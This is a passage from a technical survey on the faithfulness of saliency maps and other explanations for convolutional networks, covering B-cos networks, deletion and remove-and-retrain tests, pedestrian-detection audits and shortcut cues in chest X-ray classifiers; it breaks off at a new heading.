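Bilodeau and colleagues studied methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, when the function is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which averages an input's effect over many combinations of the other inputs.

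Consider two functions of a single input,

$$g_1(x) = x, \qquad g_2(x) = 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 6\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5).$$

Both functions equal 0 at the baseline $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 1$, so any complete method gives the input a score of 1 in both cases. But the gradient at $x = 1$ distinguishes them, since it is 1 for the first function and −2 for the second. A positive score therefore doesn't show that raising the input would raise the output.

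The theorem extends this to any two behaviours near an input, provided that the baseline lies further away and the networks under consideration are flexible enough. If someone uses only the score of a complete and linear method to decide which behaviour a network has, then

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1,$$

where both are worst cases over all such networks. Flipping a coin achieves 1. The gradient can answer the question perfectly if the changes of interest are small enough, but it has no such guarantee for larger ones.

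As with the theorems about feature visualisation, the worst case may never occur in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also examined averages. They prove that for functions of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution and suitable baselines, the score and the slope at $x = 1$ differ in sign more than a quarter of the time.

They then trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and tested whether a pixel's score could predict if raising the pixel would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the pixel at all. Integrated gradients, SHAP, the gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages maps over noisy copies of the input) did about as well as guessing. The results were similar for pixel changes from 1% to 50% of the full range. On tabular data, the gradient and the other local methods sometimes did much better, perhaps because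 the networks had learned simpler functions. One pixel rarely matters much in an image, so the experiment doesn't show that maps fail to identify important regions.

Their alternative is to change the input many times and record the network's output. For ten pixels of a watermark and a network whose output can't change faster than its input, about 20,000 runs would have a more than 90% chance of detecting a sensitivity above 1%, with no false alarms. Occlusion is a much smaller experiment of the same kind.

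*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) derives a different limit, which is that no ranking of correlated inputs by importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose two neighbouring pixels always have the same value. The filters (1, 0) and (0, 1) then give identical outputs on all the data, and retraining might produce either. A faithful ranking has to change when the filter does, so a ranking that stays the same is wrong about one of the filters. Calling the pixels tied avoids the conflict but leaves the ranking incomplete. The paper works out the details for decision-tree ensembles and a type of linear regression, not for convolutional networks, but neighbouring pixels in images are also often strongly correlated.

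### Networks with exact explanations

Another response to these problems is to change the network instead of the map. *B-cos Networks* (2022) replaces every linear operation in a network with one that rewards alignment between weights and input. Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, define it as

$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = (\hat w \cdot x)\;\lvert\cos(x, \hat w)\rvert^{B-1},$$

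where $\hat w$ is the weight vector scaled to length 1. With $B = 1$ this is an ordinary inner product. With a larger $B$, inputs at an angle to the weights give much weaker outputs, and the output reaches its maximum, the length of $x$, only when the two align.

For the spike filter (−1, 2, −1), an ordinary inner product gives 6 for the spike (0, 3, 0) and 2 for the plateau edge (0, 2, 2), a ratio of 3. With $B = 2$, the outputs are 2 and about 0.24, a ratio of 8.5. This makes the weights a better template, but the output still grows with the strength of the input, so an edge 8.5 times as strong would match the spike's response.

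For a given input, the cosine factor is a number that rescales the weights. Because the network also has no biases, it computes $W(x)\,x$ for some matrix $W(x)$. Multiplying a class's row of $W(x)$ by the input, entry by entry, gives contributions that add up exactly to the class score. Unlike in a ReLU network, this row isn't the gradient of the score, because the gradient also includes the input's effect on the cosine.

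Böhle and colleagues also claim that alignment protects the weights from distractors, such as the background of a photograph. In two toy tasks with the same target but different distractors, the best linear classifiers had quite different weights, as expected from the earlier examples of suppressors. With a high $B$, the weights converged to the same direction in both tasks. The group also built B-cos versions of several standard image networks, the best of which exceeded 80% accuracy on ImageNet. They report that these versions were about as accurate as the originals and that their explanations were better than those from other methods.

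These explanations are exact for one input, but they still don't reliably predict what happens when it changes. Take a B-cos unit with weights (1, 0), $B = 2$ and the input (1, 1). Its output is 0.71, all of which is attributed to the first component. Yet raising the second component to 2 lowers the output to 0.45, because the input is then less aligned with the weights. A component with zero contribution can therefore still affect the output.

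### Recent comparisons on convolutional networks

*B-cos GNNs* (2026), which extends the design to networks that process graphs, argues that the effective templates of ordinary ReLU networks can't generally be read as measures of alignment. Satkiewicz and colleagues, by contrast, argue that standard trained networks already have meaningful alignment, and that their softened version of the effective template can reveal it without retraining.

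The table compares saliency maps for ResNet-50, with results averaged over 1,000 ImageNet validation images. Infidelity measures the error when a map is used to predict how the model's output responds to altered inputs. Focus measures how much of the map falls on the right class in a mosaic of several photographs. Sensitivity measures how much the map changes when the image changes slightly.

| Map | Infidelity (lower is better) | Focus (higher is better) | Sensitivity (lower is better) |
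|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 83.3 | 0.634 | 0.952 |
| SmoothGrad | 66.9 | 0.640 | 0.639 |
| Integrated gradients | 66.8 | 0.626 | 0.788 |
| Softened template | 6.0 | 0.746 | 0.119 |

Integrated gradients was modestly better than the plain gradient on two measures and slightly worse on a third, Focus, despite using many templates instead of one. The softened template was much better on all three. Replacing gradients with softened templates in four kinds of map clearly improved results in 33 of 40 comparisons across ResNet-50 and VGG11, another convolutional network.

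Satkiewicz and colleagues were testing their own method, and the results varied widely between images. One version, which repeatedly adjusts the image in the direction of the softened template, also did worse on a check of whether maps differ between classes. The researchers suggest this may be because classes share visual features, but the maps may also be less specific to the class than they look. All the images came from ImageNet, so the comparison doesn't show which map would work best on photographs from an unfamiliar camera.

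## Measuring faithfulness when the inputs change

Testing whether a saliency map is still faithful on photographs from a new camera requires scoring it on those photographs. The most common methods measure how the network's output changes when parts of an image are deleted. Deletion produces images unlike those the network was trained on, so it adds a second distribution shift to the one under study.

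### Deletion and insertion scores

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed two automatic scores for maps of pixel importance, arguing that people's judgements can't show whether a map identifies the true cause of a network's decision. For the deletion score, a program removes pixels a few at a time, starting with those the map ranks as most important, and records the probability of the class after each step. The score is the area under the curve of these probabilities. If the network does rely on the top-ranked pixels, the probability falls quickly and the area is small. The insertion score adds pixels to an empty image in the same order, so a larger area is better.

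The toy network from the previous sections gave the signal (0, 0, 3, 0, 0, 2, 2, 2) a score of 4. We can turn a score $s$ into a probability with $1/(1 + e^{-s})$. Gradient times input ranks the third value first, then the seventh, eighth and sixth. The other four values are already zero, so deleting them changes nothing. The table compares deleting the four nonzero values in this order with deleting them in reverse.

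| Values deleted | Score, map's order | Probability | Score, reverse order | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.98 | 4 | 0.98 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.27 | 4 | 0.98 |
| 2 | −3 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 3 | −3 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.28 for the map's order and 0.90 for the reverse. Insertion in the map's order passes through the same inputs as deletion in the reverse order, so the map's insertion score is also 0.90. Integrated gradients assigns different amounts to the four values than the map does, but it ranks them in the same order, so its scores are identical.

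The filler and the starting image also matter. According to *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022), the original tests replaced pixels with a constant, such as black or an average colour, and one version of insertion started from a blurred copy of the image. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because its first steps stay close to the real image, while insertion starts from an arbitrary one. It also finds that sharp maps do better on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion. The choice of score can therefore determine which method ranks first, and the paper's own method does best on deletion.

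### Deleted pixels as unfamiliar inputs

In the table, the second deletion in the map's order lowers the score from −1 to −3. As with occlusion, removing the middle of the plateau creates a spike that was not in the original signal, so the drop partly measures the effect of that spike.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) shows how much accuracy a network can lose when its inputs change. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs classified 76.68% of such photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after the researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant colour. A new ResNet-50, trained on photographs altered in the same way, reached 63.53%. The altered photographs therefore still contained most of the information the task requires, and the first network failed mainly because it had not been trained on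 photographs like them.

### Retraining on the altered images

Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed retraining the network before measuring how much accuracy it loses, a procedure they call ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They compute a map for every training and test image, replace the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour, and train a new network from scratch on the altered images. If the map is good, the new network should be much less accurate. They tested 18 kinds of map on ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs, deleting between 10% and 90% of the pixels. Each result is the average of five training runs.

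The plain gradient, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop all did worse than deleting pixels at random, although all three had seemed to work when the model wasn't retrained. SmoothGrad didn't help. Squaring its noisy maps before averaging them, or taking their variance, did far better than random deletion.

Retraining has a cost besides computing time, which is that the network being tested is no longer the one being explained. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, and one of their own examples shows why it matters. They generated data with 16 inputs,

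$$x = \frac{az}{10} + d\eta + \frac{\varepsilon}{10},$$

where the label depends on the sign of $z$, and $a$ is nonzero only for the first four inputs. They then deleted the twelve inputs without signal first, as the worst possible map would. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, it stayed level until all twelve were gone, which they count as a success for ROAR.

But the noise $\eta$ enters all 16 inputs, so the other twelve are suppressors, and deleting them harms a linear classifier that relies on them. A retrained classifier can cancel the noise with the four remaining inputs. The test without retraining therefore correctly measured what the original classifier depended on, while ROAR correctly showed where the label information was.

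*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) gives a starker example with two pixels. The label equals the first pixel, and the second is random. If a network relies on the second pixel, a correct map highlights it, but a retrained network can still predict the label perfectly after that pixel is deleted. A map that always highlights the first pixel gets a better ROAR score, even though it contains no information about the network.

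They then looked for the same problem in ResNets trained on small photographs, house numbers and birds. Blurring a map can't add information about the network, because the blur uses only the map. Yet a Gaussian blur improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and the average score on ROAD, a variant of ROAR intended to reduce such distortions, in 78 of 81.

The likely reason is the shape of the deleted area. On the bird photographs, deleting a random half of the pixels left a retrained network 71.0% accurate, but deleting a solid rectangle of the same area left it 28.2% accurate. A network can often make up for a missing pixel from its neighbours, but not in the middle of a large hole. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two best methods seemed to remove whole objects while the others scattered their deletions, so part of that advantage may come from shape. *Fine-Grained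 Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported that smoothing its own maps brought their ROAR results on CIFAR-10 level with Grad-CAM's, which also suggests that shape matters.

### Training on altered inputs from the start

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) dispute part of the case for ROAR. They argue that if a particular trained network's confidence falls after someone replaces features in its input, the replacement clearly caused the fall. But the training data never determined how the network should respond to such inputs, so its response depends on accidents such as its random starting weights, whereas people expect an explanation to reflect what the network learned.

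To address this, they add a second copy of every input to each training batch, with the same label but with most of the content deleted at random, so the training data includes partial inputs. Unlike ROAR, this method can test individual explanations of the network actually in use.

Hase and colleagues tested this training on BERT, a transformer that processes text. Accuracy on intact text fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets, while accuracy on text with random deletions rose by up to 22.9 points. Explanation scores also changed. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions, deleting the words that LIME ranked highest lowered an ordinary network's confidence by 52.0 points, but the specially trained network's by only 36.3. For the best method they tested, the drop shrank from 72.8 to 47.8 points. They conclude that high scores are easier to get with unfamiliar inputs, because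 more deletions can be found that push the network's confidence to an extreme.

This remedy requires control over training, so it can't help someone auditing a finished network. Hase and colleagues also say that it may not entirely remove the influence of random starting weights. In images, deleting pixels according to a saliency map tends to remove connected regions, and a large hole might still be out of distribution for a network trained with scattered pixels missing. Training on partial images from one hospital also doesn't put partial images from another hospital in distribution.

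### Faithfulness to the network and to the task

The deletion score uses only the network's own output, so it concerns faithfulness to the network. ROAR measures accuracy, which requires correct labels, and so comes closer to faithfulness to the task. Eshbaugh's experiments with linear models trained to imitate networks show that the two kinds of faithfulness can differ widely.

In one experiment, a network trained to predict medical insurance costs explained 87% of their variation. A linear imitation was faithful to the network, with an imitation score of 0.92, but explained only 67% of the variation, less than the 78% explained by a linear model fitted directly to the data. The imitation missed what made the network better than a linear model.

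The house-price experiment adds a distribution shift. For districts with incomes like those in training, the imitation's error in predicting prices was 0.199 larger than the network's. In the richest tenth of districts, the imitation's error was 0.086 smaller than the network's. The imitation score was about the same in both groups, so the explanation described the network about equally well in each. The network predicted prices less accurately in the richest districts, and the imitation's accuracy happened to fall less.

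The same caution applies to saliency maps. A map that marks the tumour on a slide from a new hospital matches a pathologist's judgement, but it is unfaithful if the network responded to the stain instead.

### Pedestrian detection in two collections of driving video

*Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (Florez-Zela, 2026) uses deletion to compare explanations of one convolutional network in two settings. The network, YOLOv8s, is a small model for detecting objects. Its convolutional backbone extracts features, its neck combines features at different resolutions, and its head predicts boxes and classes in a single pass. It was trained on COCO, a general collection of photographs, and its weights stayed fixed throughout. The test images came from PIE and JAAD, two collections of video recorded from moving cars.

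Florez-Zela sampled 6,000 labelled pedestrians from each collection, of which the detector found 4,386 in PIE and 4,747 in JAAD. From these he chose 300 per collection, divided equally between low, medium and high confidence. He fixed the boundaries between these groups before computing any explanations. The strength of a detection in an altered image $x$ is

$$f(x) = \max_b \,\mathrm{IoU}(b, b_0)\, s_b,$$

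where $b_0$ is the original box, $b$ is any box that the detector now labels as a person, and $s_b$ is its confidence. A box with an overlap of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.5 therefore gives 0.4.

The main explanation method was D-RISE, introduced in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020). It hides random parts of the image 2,000 times and gives high scores to places that tend to be visible when the detection is strong. The other method, EigenCAM, maps the main direction of variation in the activations of the neck's last layer, regardless of class. Florez-Zela applied both to a crop about three times as wide and as tall as the pedestrian's box. He then blackened the crop in 25 steps, starting with the highest-scoring pixels. The largest blackened share is half the crop according to the text, but 30% according to the list of parameters. An explanation counts as more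 faithful if the area under the curve is smaller.

The detector's most confident detections appeared to have the least faithful D-RISE maps. The average area was 0.083 for the low-confidence group and 0.200 for the high-confidence group in PIE, and 0.039 and 0.161 in JAAD. However, the area was strongly correlated with $f_0$, the detection's strength in the crop before any deletion, with rank correlations of 0.70 in PIE, 0.82 in JAAD and 0.76 overall.

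Some correlation is inevitable, because the curve starts at $f_0$. If two detections start at 0.8 and 0.2 and both fall linearly to zero, their areas are 0.4 and 0.1, even though their maps are equally good. Dividing by $f_0$ removes this difference, but the result becomes unstable when $f_0$ is close to zero. Florez-Zela therefore compared the two collections only among detections of similar strength.

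| Detection strength | Area in PIE minus area in JAAD | 95% interval | Detections (PIE, JAAD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.005 | −0.004 to 0.015 | 30, 76 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.034 | 0.013 to 0.055 | 47, 40 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.043 | 0.023 to 0.063 | 69, 61 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.048 | 0.030 to 0.066 | 122, 81 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.011 | −0.013 to 0.034 | 32, 42 |

In the three middle groups, D-RISE was less faithful in PIE, and the differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Average strength in these groups differed by at most 0.013 between the collections, so strength can hardly explain the gap. Dividing the areas by $f_0$ did not remove the gap in any of the three groups.

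EigenCAM showed no significant differences between the collections after correction. Its areas also rose with detection strength (correlation 0.74), so the problem isn't limited to D-RISE. Its average area was 0.350, against 0.112 for D-RISE, but this comparison favours D-RISE because D-RISE builds its maps by hiding parts of the image, much as the test does.

The result shows that a faithfulness score from one collection may not hold in the other, even for the same detector and equally strong detections. It doesn't show that faithfulness fell when the detector was used outside its training data, because the detector was trained on neither collection and there was no comparison on COCO. Florez-Zela notes that pedestrians' size, lighting and partial concealment may differ between the collections. Nobody retrained the detector on images with black patches, so the scores might also differ because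 the patches disturb it less in one collection.

### Consistency and sensitivity

Another approach avoids strange images by using only the kinds of changes that were used in training. *COSE* (Daroya, Sun and Maji, 2023) applies everyday transformations such as flips, small rotations, blur and changes of brightness. If the predicted class stays the same, the map should also stay the same, apart from moving with the image. *COSE* reverses any flip or rotation of the map and measures its similarity to the original map with SSIM. The average similarity is the map's consistency.

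If the predicted class changes, the map should change as well. Sensitivity is the average of one minus the similarity in these cases. It also includes cases where the image stays the same but an earlier version of the network, saved during training, gives a different answer. The combined score is the harmonic mean

$$\mathrm{COSE} = \frac{2 \times \text{consistency} \times \text{sensitivity}}{\text{consistency} + \text{sensitivity}}.$$

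A method that marks the centre of every image has no sensitivity, so its combined score is 0. Consistency of 0.9 with sensitivity of 0.1 gives only 0.18, while 0.5 for both gives 0.5. A method that produces pure noise would have high sensitivity but little consistency, so it would also score low, which guards against a weakness of SSIM that Binder and colleagues pointed out.

Daroya and colleagues scored seven methods on eight kinds of network and five datasets. Grad-CAM had the highest average, 64.7%, and came first in 65% of the settings. It scored only 44.0% on ResNet-50 with a dataset of 200 bird species. Daroya and colleagues suggest that its broad patches can't capture the small details that distinguish similar species. Every method scored higher on average for transformers than for convolutional networks.

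The scores don't measure whether a map is right. A network might recognise a bird by its breast in the original photograph and by the background in a darker copy. A faithful map would then change, and its consistency score would fall. Because the networks were trained with these transformations, a high score also doesn't show how the maps behave on images from a new scanner.

### Activations that move away from a dictionary

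For explanations built from a dictionary of directions inside a network, Lim and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no labels. Their bound in the opening section limits how far the main directions of the activations can move when the second-moment matrix $M$ changes. They also prove what such a movement costs. Let $\Delta$ be the distance between the dictionary's span and the span of the new activations' main directions, and let $L$ be the average squared length of the activations that the dictionary's span misses. Then

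$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\Delta^2 \;\le\; L - L_{\text{best}} \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_1 - \lambda_d}{2}\Delta^2,$$

where $L_{\text{best}}$ is the loss for the best span of the same dimension $r$. For the new data, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_d$ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $M$, and $\gamma$ is the gap between its $r$-th and next eigenvalues.

Suppose the new activations have an average squared size of 4 along one axis and 1 along the other, and the dictionary has a single direction. The average squared reconstruction error is 1 if that direction points along the first axis, and 1.75 if it is tilted 30 degrees away from it.

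A dictionary can miss part of the activations and still be faithful, because the missed part may not affect the output. Lim and colleagues tested faithfulness by deleting the dictionary's 32 most important features for each input and measuring the fall in the model's output score, where a larger fall is better. The table shows the results for GPT-2 Small on prompts designed to cause errors, before and after two adjustments to the dictionary.

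| Dictionary | Distance $\Delta$ | Normalised fall in output score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.63 | 0.74 |
| Rotated to the new span | 0 | 0.44 |
| Refitted to the new activations | 5.88 | 0.85 |
| Rotated, then refitted | 1.59 | 0.96 |

Closing the distance completely made the explanation worse by this measure. Refitting improved it but left most of the distance in place. The bound therefore concerns how much of the activations a dictionary can represent, and doesn't guarantee causal faithfulness. Combining the two adjustments worked best and required only about 2,000 unlabelled activations.

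Lim and colleagues tested their method on three language models and illustrated the geometry on a small fully connected network, but they did not test a convolutional network. Such a test could start from dictionaries like those Gorton made for InceptionV1. Each position in a convolutional layer has its own vector of channel activations, so $M$ would be an average over positions as well as images. A shift that only rearranged features would therefore leave $M$ unchanged.

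One would then compute $M$ for several new sources of images, such as the hospitals in Camelyon17, and remove the dictionary's most important features on both familiar and new images. If the change in $M$ is a useful warning, removing the features should affect the class score least, relative to its effect on familiar images, for the sources where $M$ changes most.

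## Whether explanations reveal that a network will fail on new data

Developers often hope that a saliency map or a description of a unit will expose a spurious correlation before a network is deployed. In a well-known 2016 example, Ribeiro and others used LIME to show that an image classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Someone who sees such a map can guess that the network will fail on wolves in summer, even without any summer photographs to test it on.

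To reveal that a network will fail on new data, a map has to highlight the misleading cue while the network still appears accurate, and a sound network must not produce a similar map. Several favourable cases meet only part of this standard, because the researchers already knew that the network failed elsewhere or had planted the cue themselves.

### Hospital markers in chest X-rays

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained convolutional networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and tested them on X-rays from Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network ranks a randomly chosen positive image above a randomly chosen negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. A network trained on both sources reached 0.931 on new X-rays from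 the same two hospitals and 0.815 on those from Indiana.

The 0.931 figure was misleading even for the two hospitals. The same network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images, so ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, whatever the lungs looked like, scored 0.861. A network could therefore score well on the combined images by recognising the hospital.

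Zech and colleagues trained a separate network only to identify which of two hospitals an image came from. It was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from each hospital. Heat maps for this network highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but the network could identify the hospital without it. When the researchers divided each image into 49 regions, an average of 35.7 regions were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty.

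These maps explain the network that identifies hospitals, not the pneumonia detector, so they show that information about the hospital was available but not that the detector used it. Better evidence that it did comes from a further experiment, in which Zech and colleagues assembled training sets of the same size that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and NIH | AUC, same hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
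|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly an image's hospital predicted pneumonia in the training data, the better the networks did on new images from the training hospitals and the worse they did on images from Indiana, which was not in the training data. The Indiana figures are uncertain because only 39 of its images showed pneumonia, but the pattern was similar when the NIH had the higher rate of pneumonia. The experiment revealed the problem by comparing performance across hospitals, without using any explanation map.

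DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way as several published COVID-19 detectors and applied saliency maps to them. They took the positive images from scientific publications and websites and the negative ones from the NIH. On X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, the networks lost half of their predictive performance. The saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted image edges, arrows and markers labelling the patient's left or right side.

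DeGrave and colleagues then edited the images to test what the maps suggested. Swapping the side markers between a positive and a negative image changed the output significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the picture raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, which suggests that the networks also used patients' positioning. The edits are much stronger evidence than the maps alone because they show how the detector's output changes when the suspected cue is changed.

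However, the researchers had measured the loss of performance in Valencia before they turned to the maps, so the maps helped to explain a failure that was already known. Maps may still be useful when external data are available, because a test at one other hospital can miss a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets. A detector that relied on either could do well in Valencia and then fail at a hospital where that feature had a different correlation with COVID-19. The researchers concluded that genuine signs of the disease accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance.

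### Errors predicted from descriptions of units

A description of a unit can sometimes predict a particular error. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), Mu and Andreas extended Network Dissection so that a label could combine several concepts with "and", "or" and "not". They looked for units that strongly supported a class in a scene classifier, then pasted something that fitted the unit's label into a photograph of a different scene. In their examples, the classifier changed its answer as the label suggested. The edited photographs are unlike the training photographs, so they test the description on unfamiliar inputs. The examples show that such predictions sometimes succeed, but they don't give a success rate.

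Singla and Feizi's *Salient ImageNet* (2021) covers many more units. People looked at photographs and heat maps for units near the end of an ImageNet classifier and judged whether each unit responded to the object itself or to something that merely accompanied it. The researchers then added noise to the corresponding parts of photographs and measured how much accuracy fell. If noise in the background alone lowers accuracy for a class, the network depends on that background in some way. As with deletion tests, though, part of the loss may come from the unfamiliar noise.

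### Better maps and better generalisation

If saliency maps reveal reliance on spurious cues, a network that generalises better should also have better maps. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019), Viviano, Simpson and colleagues tested this by training versions of ResNet-18 to ignore everything outside a marked region of each image.

They compared ordinary training with five alternatives. "Masked" training uses only images in which the pixels outside the region have been shuffled. ActDiff uses the original image $x$ as well as the shuffled copy $x_{\text{masked}}$, and adds a penalty to the usual classification loss:

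$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\lVert o(x_{\text{masked}}) - o(x) \rVert_2 ,$$

where $o$ is the vector of activations in a late layer and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Adversarial training has the same aim, but uses a second network that tries to tell the two sets of activations apart. GradMask and RRR (short for "right for the right reasons") instead penalise large input gradients outside the region.

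To score a map, the researchers selected as many of its highest-scoring pixels as there were pixels in the marked region, and computed the intersection over union of the two sets. If a share $h$ of the selected pixels lies inside the region, the score is

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{h}{2-h}.$$

A score of 0.33 therefore means about half of the selected pixels are inside, and a score of 0.05 means about a tenth are.

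In an artificial task, the network had to tell whether an image contained one cross or two. In the training images, a small box also gave the answer by appearing in the bottom left corner for one cross and the bottom right for two. In the test images, these positions were reversed. The ordinary network relied on the box and scored an AUC of 0, meaning it ranked every pair of test images in the wrong order. ActDiff and adversarial training learned to use the crosses. GradMask and RRR kept the network from relying on the box but trained unstably. All four moved the maps away from the box, and across training runs higher overlap went with higher AUC. Even here, masked training was an exception, because it generalised although its maps still highlighted the box.

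Viviano and colleagues then built two tasks from real X-rays. In the first, the networks had to detect an enlarged heart. In training, 90% of the positive images came from one of two hospital collections, and in testing 90% came from the other. The marked region was a circle that excluded the edges of the image, where differences between the collections were visible. In the second, the networks had to detect pneumonia, with a similar reversal between X-rays taken from the front and from the back. Here the marked regions were boxes that experts had drawn around signs of disease.

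The ordinary network scored 0.93 on the heart task when hospital and disease were uncorrelated, and 0.76 on the pneumonia task when view and disease were uncorrelated. The table gives the results when the correlation was present in training and reversed in testing. The overlap was calculated for integrated gradients.

| Training | AUC, hospital task | Overlap | AUC, view task | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
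| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

ActDiff helped most in the view task, where it raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68. But the overlap fell from 0.05 to 0.02, and it also fell for maps made with input gradients or occlusion. Someone who chose between the two networks by their maps would have chosen the network without ActDiff, which did far worse than guessing. In the hospital task, ActDiff produced the best maps but only a small gain in AUC. The maps could also improve when there was no shift to correct. Without the hospital correlation, GradMask raised the overlap from 0.42 to 0.48, while the AUC stayed almost the same at 0.94.

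The overlaps in the view task are all very low. A map that highlighted random pixels would also score about 0.05 if the marked region covered a tenth of the image. So the ordinary network's maps may have had little to do with the marked regions, and small differences between such scores may not mean much. Still, the maps did not visibly change when performance went from complete failure to moderate success, which counts against using them as a warning.

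The researchers also obtained the gains in AUC after tuning each method on validation images in which the correlation was already reversed, as in the test. When the validation images had the same correlation as the training images, they could not tune the penalties, so they set $\lambda$ to 1. In the view task, ActDiff then scored 0.33 on the test, compared with 0.37 for ordinary training. The ordinary network had scored 0.92 on validation, so neither that score nor the penalty would have protected a developer who had no data from elsewhere.

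Viviano and colleagues used small medical datasets with large shifts, and they say that other settings need study before anyone can conclude that good maps and good generalisation are unrelated. They add that methods for controlling a network's features without marked regions might show a closer relationship. They also note that the penalties can't remove a misleading cue inside the region, and that a filter learned inside the region may respond to similar features outside it.

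### Cues that a map can't separate from the disease

Suppose an image has four pixels, of which the first two show the lungs and the last two show the background. Disease adds 1 to each lung pixel. Scanner B adds 1 to every pixel, while scanner A adds nothing. In the training data, every healthy patient was scanned on scanner A and every diseased patient on scanner B. The table compares two linear filters.

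| Image | Pixels | Filter (1, 1, 0, 0) | Filter (1, 1, −1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: healthy, scanner A | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Training: diseased, scanner B | 2, 2, 1, 1 | 4 | 2 |
| New: diseased, scanner A | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| New: healthy, scanner B | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 0 |

Both filters separate the training images perfectly. On the new images, the filter (1, 1, 0, 0) can't distinguish a diseased patient from a healthy one. But its saliency map, computed as gradient times input, is (1, 1, 0, 0) for both new images, so all the importance is in the lungs and the map perfectly overlaps the region an expert would mark. The map shows which part of the image produces the network's score, but not whether the brightness there comes from disease or from the scanner.

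The filter (1, 1, −1, −1) gets every image right, although half of its weights are outside the lungs. The background pixels are suppressors, which cancel the scanner's effect. An expert who judged the two filters by the location of their weights would reject the better one. Something similar could have happened with ActDiff. Shuffling the background pixels doesn't change their average brightness, so the penalty would allow a network to subtract that average. Viviano and colleagues did not test whether their networks did this.

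Real X-rays contain cues of this kind. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department's scanner came from a different manufacturer than those on the inpatient wards, and the hospital stored that scanner's images with light and dark inverted. A network could tell the two departments' images apart without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. Zech and colleagues noticed the inversion only when they looked through the images. A heat map can't show the inversion by highlighting a region, because the inversion affects every pixel.

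A heat map that highlights the right areas can also be falsely reassuring. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux classified X-rays as COVID-19, ordinary pneumonia or normal. Their heat maps, made with layer-wise relevance propagation, highlighted areas that radiologists also consider important, yet they still found evidence of a bias in the data.

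For cues without a location in the image, testing the data may work better than explaining the network. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that are each trained to detect one kind of shortcut. If such a detector can separate the COVID-19 images in a dataset from the others, the dataset contains that shortcut. This test found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had assembled. The test shows which shortcuts a diagnostic network could exploit, but not whether a particular network does exploit them. It also requires someone to think of sharpness or contrast as a possible cue. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* also examines the data, selecting images for people to review before they train a model.

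### Cues that nobody suspects

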